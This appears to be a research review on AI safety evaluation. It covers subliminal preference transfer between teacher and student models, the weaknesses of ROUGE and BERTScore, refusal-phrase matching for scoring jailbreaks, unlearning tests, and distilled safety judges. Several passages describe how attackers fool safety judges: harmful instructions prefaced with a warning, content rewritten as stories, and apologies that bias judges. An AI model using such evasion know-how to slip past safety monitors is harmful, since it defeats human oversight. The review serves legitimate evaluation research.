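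A shared base model now appears very helpful but not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on number sequences and counted how many came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students met this criterion, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When their architectures differed, 14% met it, with a median rise of 2.5 points. Chance would rarely produce more than about 4%.

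Researchers also disagree about LoRA's role. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. One student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed from those in training, and they found none in Llama 3.1. But Tang and colleagues observed the effect under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

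These results suggest that any hidden transfer between Code Llama and DeepSeek-R1 would be weak, because the models have different architectures and origins. The student also had about 340 examples, compared with 10,000 in Nief and colleagues' experiments. But its training data was ordinary language, and Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text of that kind. The risk would be greater if an organisation used one version of a model to teach another version of the same model. Deleting every visible trace of an unwanted preference from the training text might then not stop the student from acquiring it.

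## Do text-similarity scores mislead when the question is whether an output is safe?

Text-similarity scores often mislead about safety, largely for the same reasons as they do for comments on code. The evidence for this is strongest for false statements and for tests of whether a model has forgotten something. In one direct comparison on harmful content, the results partly favoured ROUGE, although no score did well.

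### Using ROUGE to label false answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) is the closest test of these scores on a safety question. It concerns hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models make. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered about 11,600 questions from three public collections, NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The researchers labelled each answer in two ways. One method used ROUGE-L to compare the answer with a reference answer and counted it as false if it scored below 0.3, a threshold used in earlier studies. For the other, GPT-4o-mini judged the answer, given the question and the reference.

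Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open.

| | ROUGE-L below 0.3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged, out of 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Correct answers flagged, out of 130 | 100 | 24 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Agreement with people | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The counts are reconstructed from the published precision and recall, and their Cohen's kappa matches the published "agreement". ROUGE missed few false answers but also flagged 77% of the correct ones. The paper's discussion describes ROUGE as having high precision but missing many hallucinations, but its table shows the reverse.

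The false alarms follow from the ROUGE-L formula. If the reference is one word and a correct answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1), which falls below 0.3 once the answer has six words. One question was when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference was "1813". The model's answer, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", scores 0.15 and counts as false. For another question, the reference was "24 episodes", and the model's wrong answer, "23 episodes", scores 0.50 and counts as correct.

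The 200 answers were a hard sample for ROUGE, because the researchers deliberately included cases where it disagreed with the judge. ROUGE was correct on 97 answers and the judge on 173, so they must have agreed on at least 70, and an appendix is wrong to suggest that all 200 were disagreements. Measured against the judge's labels on all the answers, ROUGE's precision was 0.73 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. These figures are a better guide to ordinary use, although the judge's mistakes affect them.

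Even so, the distortion was large. Mistral answered 39.0% of NQ-Open questions correctly according to the judge's labels, but only 7.8% according to ROUGE's. When the researchers added five examples of short answers to the prompt, the judge's figure fell slightly, to 35.8%, while ROUGE's rose to 20.9%. Someone relying on ROUGE would have concluded that the examples made the model almost three times as accurate, but they had mainly made its answers shorter.

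BERTScore did not solve the problem. The researchers compared the metrics by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one (guessing gives 0.5). Against the judge's labels, ROUGE reached 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, BERTScore 0.77 and 0.73, and BLEU 0.62 and 0.68. A metric that compares meanings is therefore not necessarily more reliable than one that counts words. BERTScore probably gives "23" and "24" similar vectors, and extra words lower its precision just as they lower ROUGE's.

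### When bad labels make a detector look good

Researchers mainly use such labels to test hallucination detectors, which predict from a model's behaviour whether its answer is false. One simple detector is perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's words were under the model. For Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE's labels but 0.584 with the judge's labels.

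*The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Perplexity lost about three-quarters of its margin above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. This was the largest drop for any established detector. For Llama, perplexity's score hardly changed on NQ-Open and rose from 0.733 to 0.789 on TriviaQA.

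Answer length explains much of the difference. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, a detector that only counted length scored 0.934 against ROUGE's labels and 0.634 against the judge's. ROUGE greatly exaggerates the tendency of false answers to be longer, so any detector that responds to length looks accurate.

To test this, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding facts. On NQ-Open, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. Repetition can also change an answer's label. A correct five-word answer to a question with a one-word reference scores 0.33 and passes, but the same answer given twice scores 0.18 and fails. An organisation that used ROUGE to choose a monitor for false medical advice might pick one that mostly detects long answers.

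Few of these questions had much to do with safety. A wrong answer about the number of television episodes, for example, would not harm anyone. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) also used TruthfulQA, which includes questions about health and law, where false answers are more relevant to safety. On TruthfulQA, hallucination metrics correlated weakly or not at all with one another. UniEval appeared to perform well on parts of another dataset only because it classified nearly everything as hallucinated.

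### A refusal can look like an offer to help

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to break into another person's email, and the reference is the refusal "I can't explain how to get into someone else's email account". A reply that opens with "I can explain how to get into someone else's email account" matches ten of the eleven words, for a ROUGE-L of 0.91. The refusal "Sorry, but that would be illegal" matches none and scores 0. Translation metrics also handle negation poorly, but here the change from "can't" to "can" separates a safe reply from a dangerous one. Adding instructions after the opening would lower the harmful reply's score, but adding a long explanation of why the request is wrong would lower a refusal's score just as much.

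A better reference would not help much, because replies can be safe or harmful in many ways. A safe reply might refuse, explain the law or help the person recover their own account. A harmful one might describe any of several methods. Low similarity to either a reference refusal or a harmful reference answer therefore does not show whether a reply is safe.

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) nevertheless found that similarity carries some information about harm. This benchmark tests how well nearly 20 metrics and judges measure the harmfulness of replies, based on whether a reply is unsafe, relevant and useful. METEOR and ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, did better than the language-model judges. One possible reason is that useful answers to the same dangerous question share technical terms that refusals and irrelevant replies lack.

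This is the best evidence in favour of similarity scores on harmful content, and it contrasts with the results for false answers. But the highest score in the benchmark was only 0.634 on a scale from 0 to 1. METEOR and ROUGE-1 also need a reference answer, which a monitor of live conversations doesn't have. BERTScore did worse in a smaller check against human labels for 120 replies. *JULI* (2025) reports that it usually overestimates harm and gives high scores even to gibberish.

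Making replies safer can also lower their similarity scores. *SaFeRDialogues* (2021) tested a chatbot on conversations in which someone had objected to an offensive remark. Adding a safety filter raised the share of replies that a classifier rated safe from 76.0% to 97.7%, but it lowered F1, a measure of word overlap with human replies, from 0.16 to 0.10. A version of the chatbot trained on such human replies scored 100% on safety and had the highest F1, 0.23. Both scores rose because the human replies were good examples of how to respond.

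### Searching for "I'm sorry"

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. To measure how often a jailbreak works, researchers have to decide which replies are harmful. A simple method is to search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count the attack as a success if none appears. Like a similarity score, phrase matching judges a reply by its wording, though it doesn't compare the reply with a reference text.

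Matching replies against a list of phrases was the second most common method in the studies that *JailbreakEval* (2024) surveyed, at 23.1%. It remains in use because it is free and instant. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 replies as its main measure, and also reports results from a model judge.

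Phrase lists can misclassify both harmful and harmless replies. The list in *LightDefense* (2025) includes "illegal", "unethical" and "OpenAI". A reply that called something illegal and then explained how to do it would count as a refusal, while one that changed the subject without using a listed phrase would count as harmful.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compared phrase matching with human ratings. Five people rated 1,361 replies to forbidden requests disguised with 17 jailbreak methods, on a scale from 0 (no use to an attacker) to 1 (fully jailbroken). Phrase matching scored the replies 0.484 too high on average, with a mean absolute error of 0.580. Together, these figures imply that about 92% of the total error came from rating replies as more harmful than they were. Giving every reply a score of 0.5 would have been more accurate, since its error could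 never exceed 0.5.

Phrase matching was no better at ranking the jailbreak methods. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking. With 17 methods, chance would produce a correlation this far from zero about one time in eight, so this does not prove that phrase matching ranks attacks backwards. But a usable measure should have a strong positive correlation. Souly and colleagues asked a language model whether each reply was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.846 with the human one.

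A model can stop refusing without becoming useful to an attacker. An earlier paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, so they tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals elsewhere tended to produce worse answers. Phrase matching therefore gives its highest scores to some of the jailbreaks that most degrade the answers.

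*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used 330 replies that contained no explicit refusals. Human labelers marked only 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. Even a perfect refusal detector would have counted all 330 as successes and been right 22% of the time. The best of the six evaluators tested, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and rates how well the reply answers each, was right 95.2% of the time.

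Other recent evaluations also separate refusal from harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instructed its human labellers to ignore disclaimers and compliant-sounding openings and to judge the substance of the whole reply. Its automated evaluators agreed with the human labellers on 89.0% of 600 replies. *SafeRBench* (2025) reasonably limits phrase matching to counting explicit refusals, and rates the risk of each answer separately.

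### Has the model forgotten, or only changed its wording?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data, copyrighted text or information about weapons. To test whether it worked, researchers ask about the removed material and compare the model's answers with the original ones, often using ROUGE-L, and they count a low score as forgetting. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still does this on the standard benchmarks TOFU (facts about invented authors) and MUSE (news and books). WMDP, a benchmark for dangerous knowledge, uses multiple-choice questions, so the evidence on ROUGE mainly concerns private and copyrighted material.

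Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, illustrate the problem with the reference "The capital of France is Paris".

| Model's answer | Published ROUGE-L | Ignoring capitals and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Some of the unfairness comes from software that treats "The" and "the" as different words. The last column recalculates the scores without that distinction, and the wrong answer still scores highest.

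ROUGE gives a low score to a correct answer in unusual wording. This raises a false alarm in a test for hallucinations, but in a test of unlearning it hides a failure by making the model seem to have forgotten something it still knows. The second error is more dangerous if the fact is someone's address.

Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a model judge. They also asked each question in several other ways and counted a fact as forgotten only if the tested model never gave it. Their results for four existing unlearning methods, on fill-in-the-blank questions about famous people, can be used to separate the effects of these two changes.

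| Method | ROUGE (0–100) | Judge, original questions | Judge, any reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 4.7 | 4.8% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 22.5 | 31.9% | 48.2% |
| NPO | 22.5 | 33.7% | 55.4% |
| GradAscent | 40.1 | 44.0% | 73.3% |

Moving from ROUGE to the judge raised the figures by at most 11 points, while rewording the questions added another 16 to 29, though an average ROUGE score and a percentage of correct answers are not strictly comparable. ROUGE missed some of the remaining knowledge, but less than was missed by asking each question in only one way. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. *BLADE* (2026) similarly found that a judge revealed leaks that word overlap had missed, but mostly confirmed which methods worked best.

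Model judges also make errors. Six people checked the verdicts of Singh and colleagues' judge on 360 answers and nearly always agreed, but they could see each verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), one person rated 192 facts without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with them 81.8% of the time (kappa = 0.64).

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the metrics without using a judge. They trained 30 models on a set of facts and 30 on similar data without those facts, so they knew which models had the knowledge. ROUGE separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79, and a version that used paraphrases reached 0.89. The best metric, which compares the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers, reached 0.95. Averaging over 400 questions did not remove ROUGE's errors, probably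 because a model can match much of an answer's wording without knowing the fact in it.

ROUGE also can't show whether a model has forgotten in an acceptable way. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that a low score does not distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that invents something. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes models that answered a question and then continued with meaningless text, but still had a perfect ROUGE score because the version used measures only recall.

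### What code feedback and safety have in common

Most causes of the metric gap appear in both settings.

| Cause | In code feedback | In safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One word decides the meaning | "Cast v to Vehicle" instead of "Car" | "I can" instead of "I can't" |
| A correct text uses other words | Declaring a list of Cars instead of casting | "Elevation" where the reference has "relief" |
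| Length changes the score | BLEU penalises a short, correct review comment | ROUGE penalises a long, correct answer |
| The reference is incomplete | A reviewer mentions one fault of three | A harmful reference describes one method of several |

None of these studies scored insecure code, but text-similarity scores should mislead there for the same reasons. In the file-access example from McAleese and colleagues, changing "/safedir" to "/safedir/" in the faulty check would block access to "/safedir2", but BLEU would rate the two versions of the program as almost identical.

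Similarity scores can also mislead about safety for reasons that don't apply to code feedback. A comment on a faulty program should always try to help, so similarity to a good comment is at least a reasonable goal. A safe reply sometimes has to withhold help, so whether high similarity is good or bad depends on what the reference contains. Harm also depends on whether the reply would work for the person who asked, which refusal phrases and shared vocabulary can't establish. The Scots Gaelic replies show that a model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer.

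An attacker may also try to defeat a safety evaluation, whereas a beginner learning Java has no reason to make bad feedback look good. For example, the attacker can ask a model to put a warning before harmful instructions, and a scorer that checks for a list of refusal phrases may then count the reply as a refusal.

Average scores can help in choosing between two systems that comment on code, but they are less useful for safety. If one reply in a thousand contains working instructions for a weapon, changing that reply's score from 1 to 0 lowers the average by only 0.001.

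## Can a small model trained on a larger model's verdicts judge safety?

A small model can learn to judge safety from a larger model's verdicts. On outputs similar to its training data, it can agree with people almost as well as the larger model does, but it can make many more mistakes when outputs have a different style or come from attacks. A small model trained only to write code feedback is less equipped to judge safety because its training included no safety labels.

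### How developers build a distilled judge

Developers build a distilled judge by having a large model evaluate several models' answers to a set of questions, then fine-tuning a smaller model to produce the same evaluations. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 105,000 questions, score each answer and explain its reasons, at a cost of about $4,000. They trained the open model Vicuna in three sizes, from 7 to 33 billion weights, on 100,000 of these examples, and named the resulting judges JudgeLM. They restrict the data to academic research because OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

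A safety judge needs examples labeled for safety. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) includes some from existing collections. "How much alcohol should I serve to someone so they pass out?" is labeled "unsafe", while a request for the most vulgar thing the model can think of is labeled "safe". A judge has to learn that the politeness of a request doesn't determine whether it is safe. Some developers also have the teacher explain each label. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), for example, the teacher is instructed to reason about a request before calling it harmful or unharmful.

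### Has JudgeLM learned to judge, or only to classify?

The largest JudgeLM agreed with its teacher, GPT-4, on 89% of test pairs, so it imitated GPT-4 well, though what it learned may have included GPT-4's mistakes. On PandaLM, a separate test with human labels, the largest JudgeLM was right 75.2% of the time and the smallest 65.1%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. The largest model's lead over GPT-4 may have depended on the GPT-4 version or the prompt, because Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, later measured a newer GPT-4 at 75.8% on the same test.

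The student's size mattered more than the amount of training data. The 33-billion-weight model trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 more often (85.4%) than the 7-billion-weight model trained on 100,000 (83.7%). Some of the improvement from fine-tuning came from learning the answer format. Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-weight Vicuna failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions.

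Huang and colleagues tested JudgeLM and three other fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets and on new tasks. In every test in this table, the judge chooses between two answers.

| Accuracy | JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own test set | 82% | 84% |
| Conversations with several turns | 49% | 67% |
| Pairs in which the worse answer looks better (four sets) | 23–47% | 64–77% |
| Safety (SALAD-Bench) | 82% | 99% |

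JudgeLM nearly matched GPT-4 on familiar material but made about 14 times as many errors on safety. On pairs where the worse answer was more fluent or detailed, it did worse than guessing. Another judge, Prometheus, had learned to score single answers. Its scores correlated at 0.86 with the reference scores on its own test set, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4, but it chose correctly on only 25% of JudgeLM's pairs. Having it score each answer separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54%.

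Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier", which has learned to sort one kind of example and little else. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, an encoder 20 times smaller than the 7-billion-weight Vicuna, on JudgeLM's data. DeBERTa cannot write explanations, but it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set. A Vicuna trained on the same data scored 82.4%, so the larger model's general abilities added almost nothing on that test.

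They also argue that the judges have stopped following instructions, since telling the judges to look for factual errors hardly changed their accuracy. The paper's own safety results are less clear-cut, because at least one fine-tuned judge could still respond to an instruction about what to judge. Auto-J, which was fine-tuned on human preferences, chose correctly on 72% of the SALAD-Bench pairs with its usual prompt and 87% with a prompt about safety.

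A judge that is weak outside its training data can still be useful if its uncertain verdicts can be identified. Huang and colleagues estimated a judge's confidence from how concentrated its probability was on a few possible words, and passed the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM-7B's accuracy on SALAD-Bench from 83% to 96%. An organisation that chose a local judge for confidentiality could use a larger open model for the second check, rather than send half its outputs to another company.

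### Where safety judges get their labels

The classifier in *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, and the evaluator that Souly and colleagues built for StrongREJECT are small safety judges that learned from a larger model's verdicts. Other small judges, such as those in *SecureBreak* (2026), learned from human labels.

| Judge | Original model | Source of labels | PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
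| JudgeLM (general quality) | Vicuna, 7 to 33 billion weights | GPT-4 | None listed |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 2, 13 billion | GPT-4 | None mentioned |
| StrongREJECT evaluator | Gemma, 2 billion | GPT-4 Turbo | LoRA |
| SecureBreak judges | Open models such as Llama 3.1, 8 billion | People | QLoRA |

HarmBench's developers focused training on cases the student got wrong. In each of 15 rounds, they collected 10,000 to 15,000 answers from various chat models and had both GPT-4 and the current student classify them. They kept those on which the two disagreed, then retrained the original Llama 2 on everything kept so far. People labelled only a validation set of 600 answers, and the finished classifier agreed with their labels 93.2% of the time.

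That figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The developers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions until it did well on the same 600 answers, so the labels used to train the student already reflected those answers. The paper also reports 88.4% for GPT-4, but that score came from a prompt used in earlier research, so it does not show that the student surpassed its teacher.

The StrongREJECT evaluator most closely resembles the Code Llama student in method, since both are small open models that learned from a larger model's text through a form of LoRA. GPT-4 Turbo rated replies to forbidden requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and Gemma learned from 14,896 of those replies to give the same ratings. The ratings cost about $500, and the best version took six hours to train on one graphics card.

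The evaluator's ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini, given the instructions that GPT-4 Turbo had followed, differed by 0.077. The published averages imply that people rated about three-quarters of the replies completely harmless, which lowers both figures. On the other replies, the difference was 0.24 for the evaluator and 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini. The test requests were new to the evaluator, but they resembled part of its training data because they came from the same collection.

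Two recent results suggest that the amount of data need not be an obstacle. *SecureBreak* reports 90.1% accuracy for a fine-tuned judge and says that even a model with half a billion weights can compete with much larger ones. *HarmMetric Eval* fine-tuned a small classifier on 300 requests and replies, none of them from HarmBench, and it agreed with people on HarmBench's validation set more often than HarmBench's own classifier did. Code Llama had about 340 training examples, so the subject of its examples may matter more than their number.

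The source of the training labels is less certain for three other judges tested below, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard. *PAM* (2025) describes a judge, apparently WildGuard, whose labels came from GPT-4 and were audited by humans. It describes Llama Guard 2 as trained on public datasets and in-house adversarial prompts, but doesn't specify who labelled them. Results for these three judges are therefore better evidence about small safety judges in general than about distillation.

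### The same content told as a story

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether an answer's style changes judges' verdicts when its content stays the same. They took 100 human-labelled answers, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. The new labels matched the originals for all the lists and stories and for 99% of the news reports.

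| | False negative rate, original | False negative rate, story | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion weights) | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 unsafe answers in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. It also flagged fewer safe answers as stories, so the format seems to have made it more lenient overall. ShieldGemma and WildGuard also became more lenient, while Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. Bulleted lists slightly improved accuracy for all four judges.

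The sample was small, but the HarmBench result is unlikely to be chance. At least 12 answers changed from caught to missed, and if style had no effect, about as many should have changed the other way. WildGuard's rise from 1 missed answer to 6 could more easily be chance. Even if all five changes went in the same direction, chance would produce a result this lopsided about 6% of the time.

A false negative rate of 36% is a serious failure for an evaluator that has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", even if the judges were right to find the stories less harmful. They may have been right, because turning instructions into a story could remove useful detail. The human labels could not show a small reduction in harm, since they too were only "safe" or "unsafe".

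Deliberately deceiving a judge can cause even more errors. Eiras and colleagues made WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, miss every unsafe answer.

### The effect of an apology

Searching for "I'm sorry" is a poor way to detect refusals, and language models that judge safety can also give too much weight to such phrases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 general-purpose models pairs of equally safe answers, identical except for an apology at the start of one, so the correct verdict was a tie.

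GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic answer over the plain one by a margin of 97 percentage points. The margin was 83 points with GPT-4o and 48 with the smaller Llama 3. Command R favored the plain answer by 49 points, and the apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus. Larger models were not consistently more robust, and neither were models whose verdicts matched people's more often.

Comparing nearly identical answers exaggerates the problem, because the judge has no other basis for choosing between them. When the answers came from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points, which is still enough to reverse a close comparison.

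None of the 11 models was a distilled safety judge, but some belonged to families that developers use as teachers. GPT-4 Turbo, which favoured apologies most strongly, labelled the training data for the StrongREJECT evaluator. A student model can learn such a consistent bias from its teacher. Souly and colleagues reduced this risk by having GPT-4 Turbo rate each reply separately and telling it that disclaimers should not normally affect the score.

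Training can also address the problem directly. HarmBench's developers tested their classifier on harmful answers that began with a refusal, and it classified 95.7% correctly, compared with 45.2% for a method that mainly looked for refusals. But a judge that handles one change in style well may not handle another. The same classifier missed three times as many unsafe answers when Eiras and colleagues turned them into stories.

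### Near chance on the hard cases

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest of these tests, compared the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, with human labels for 6,642 answers. The answers came from four open models and were obtained with five methods of getting harmful answers, from direct requests to automated attacks. When harmful and harmless answers were equally common, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to direct requests was as low as 45% for one model and 58% for another.

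These figures do not apply to ordinary outputs, because the researchers asked people to label only the answers that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT evaluator had flagged from the full set. Most attempted attacks fail, and labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget, but the filtering removed the easy cases. Suppose a judge correctly passes 900 clear refusals and gets 55 of 100 flagged answers right. It is 95.5% accurate overall but close to chance on the answers that someone would need to check.

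The selection also makes judges look worse than they are because their mistakes overlap. The other judges will often wrongly flag the same answers as StrongREJECT, for the same reasons. In the published results, when all the other judges got an answer wrong, the remaining judge was right only 17 to 30% of the time. But the sample excludes any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so the study cannot measure StrongREJECT's false negative rate and may understate those of the other judges.

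The paper reports that 1,437 answers (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) harmless. The percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 21.6% of 6,642. A harmless majority also fits the paper's statement that the number of answers falls as the harm rating rises. Most answers were therefore harmless, although the paper calls the mix "relatively balanced", and the researchers had to select a balanced subset of 2,746 answers for their main comparison.

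With the percentages corrected, the sample also shows how a small distilled judge performs under attack. Of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged, people judged only 22% harmful. A difference in standards is unlikely to explain this, because people applied the broader standard. They also counted attempts to comply that would not have worked, whereas StrongREJECT is supposed to flag information that would help an attacker. The instructions for its teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, to choose the higher score when unsure may have contributed.

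Such a low figure can occur even if the judge is usually right about harmless answers. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 answers, 30 of them harmful, and a judge flags all 30 along with 1% of the rest. It flags about 130 answers, and only 23% of those are harmful. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and under the usual rule a single flagged answer counts as a success. Even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000 harmless answers. Some attacks may therefore owe their reputation to judges' errors, and correcting for those errors lowered the reported success of several.

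More worryingly, the other judges could not reliably separate StrongREJECT's correct alarms from its false ones. Checking one small judge with another adds little if both make the same mistakes. On some kinds of request, the four judges were almost unanimous but mostly wrong. A person, or a model that makes different errors, would be a more useful check.

### A student with no safety labels

JudgeLM is the closest tested case to the Code Llama student, because it learned from evaluations of general quality and then judged safety. It scored 82% on SALAD-Bench, well above guessing. The smallest JudgeLM also scored 83% on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5. A model that learned to evaluate one thing can therefore judge another fairly well.

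These results do not show that the skill transferred. Vicuna may already have been able to choose the safer answer before fine-tuning, and neither test included that version of the model. JudgeLM was also trained on far more examples than Code Llama, and its examples covered subjects including health and law.

On ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, the largest JudgeLM was 89.7% accurate, compared with 88.1% for GPT-4. But JudgeLM missed 38% of the toxic examples, while GPT-4 missed 27%. The published figures imply that only about one example in eight was toxic, so a model could miss many of them and still have high accuracy.

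Writing an explanation may not improve the verdict much either. Zhu and colleagues trained one version of the smallest JudgeLM to explain its reasons before scoring and another to score first. The first version agreed with GPT-4 on 75.5% of pairs and the second on 75.9%. This counts against the idea that learning to write good feedback is enough to make a model a better judge, although it is a single comparison.

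The Code Llama student might also find fault with every answer, because it saw only faulty programs in training. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before judging, both kept to the format they had learned. But the student was trained far less than these judges, so it may have kept more of its original ability to follow instructions.

The successes of distilled safety judges, like the gains from narrow imitation, come mostly from training on the task itself, so they give little reason to expect that a student trained only on code feedback will judge safety better than it did before. An organisation that wants a small safety judge also need not rely on transfer from code feedback. *HarmMetric Eval* needed only 300 examples, and Souly and colleagues spent about $500 on labels. It is harder to collect examples that match the styles and attacks the judge will face, and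 to have people check enough of its verdicts, including some of the answers it calls safe.

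## Does training on code feedback help a model find security flaws?

Training on security feedback can help a small code model find security flaws, but it has mostly done so in tests easier than real security review. No known study has tested whether feedback on ordinary bugs has the same effect, although security review is the safety task most like ordinary code feedback.

### Flaws in code that works

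Unlike most beginners' bugs, a security flaw can go unnoticed because the code still works. *R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cloud-init, a program that sets up cloud servers. One function fetches a new server's settings and logs them to help engineers diagnose failures. The settings can include passwords and access keys, which anyone who can read the log could steal. A small model without security training described the logging as generally safe practice and found no flaw.

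Whether code is safe can also depend on code elsewhere in the program. A line that reads the tenth item of a list is harmless if another part of the program guarantees that the list has ten items. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines can't tell whether that guarantee exists.

Most code has no security flaw. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PrimeVul, a benchmark of functions from real C and C++ projects. About 3% of them are vulnerable (6,968, against 228,800 that are not). If a model found fault with every function, as Kumar and Maarek's student might, almost all of its alarms on PrimeVul would be false.

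### Training on rewritten security reviews

*SecureReviewer* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like the Code Llama study. The researchers searched about 138,000 comments by human code reviewers and kept the 4,089 that concerned security. The proprietary model GPT-4o rewrote each comment to name the type of problem, describe its cause, explain its impact and advise a fix. Two experts checked 351 of the rewritten comments and accepted 95%. The researchers added 585 code changes on which no reviewer had commented, so the student models also saw code that needed no correction.

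They used LoRA to train three open models, including the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama. In the training loss, words naming the type of problem counted six times as much as ordinary words, and variable and function names counted three times as much.

The models had to choose one of eight categories, seven for types of security problem and one for no problem. Before training, Code Llama chose correctly 17% of the time, about what it would have scored by always picking the most common category. It often repeated the code instead of commenting on it. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 70%, and the extra weights raised it to 72%. GPT-4o without fine-tuning reached 55%.

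The student's lead over GPT-4o does not show that the student knows more about security. GPT-4o was given a human reviewer's comment when it wrote the training text, but not when it was tested. The student had also seen thousands of examples of how this dataset separates categories such as "state management" and "resource management".

The test is also a poor guide to ordinary review, since only 38 of the 300 code changes had no security problem. The researchers balanced the training and test sets by type of problem but did not separate them by project, so code from the same project could appear in both. Some of the model's mistakes suggest it relied on surface cues. When code used a map, a kind of lookup table, the model sometimes warned about simultaneous access although the real flaw was a missing check on the input.

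### How SecureBLEU changes BLEU

Liu and colleagues found BLEU inadequate for evaluating these comments. In one example, a model put an access-control problem in the category "Type and Data Handling". Its comment still scored 26.4 on BLEU, more than twice the average for their own system, because much of the wording matched the reference.

Their alternative, SecureBLEU, scores the four parts of a comment separately:

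SecureBLEU = ½ Σ w s + ½ Σ w k.

The first sum covers all the parts, and the second covers only the description, impact and advice. Each part has a weight, w. For the type of problem, s is 100 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For the other parts, s is the part's BLEU score. k is the percentage of the reference's security keywords that the model's text contains. A comment that reports no problem gets 0. In the access-control example, the two sums were 17.57 and 6.67, which gave a SecureBLEU of 12.12.

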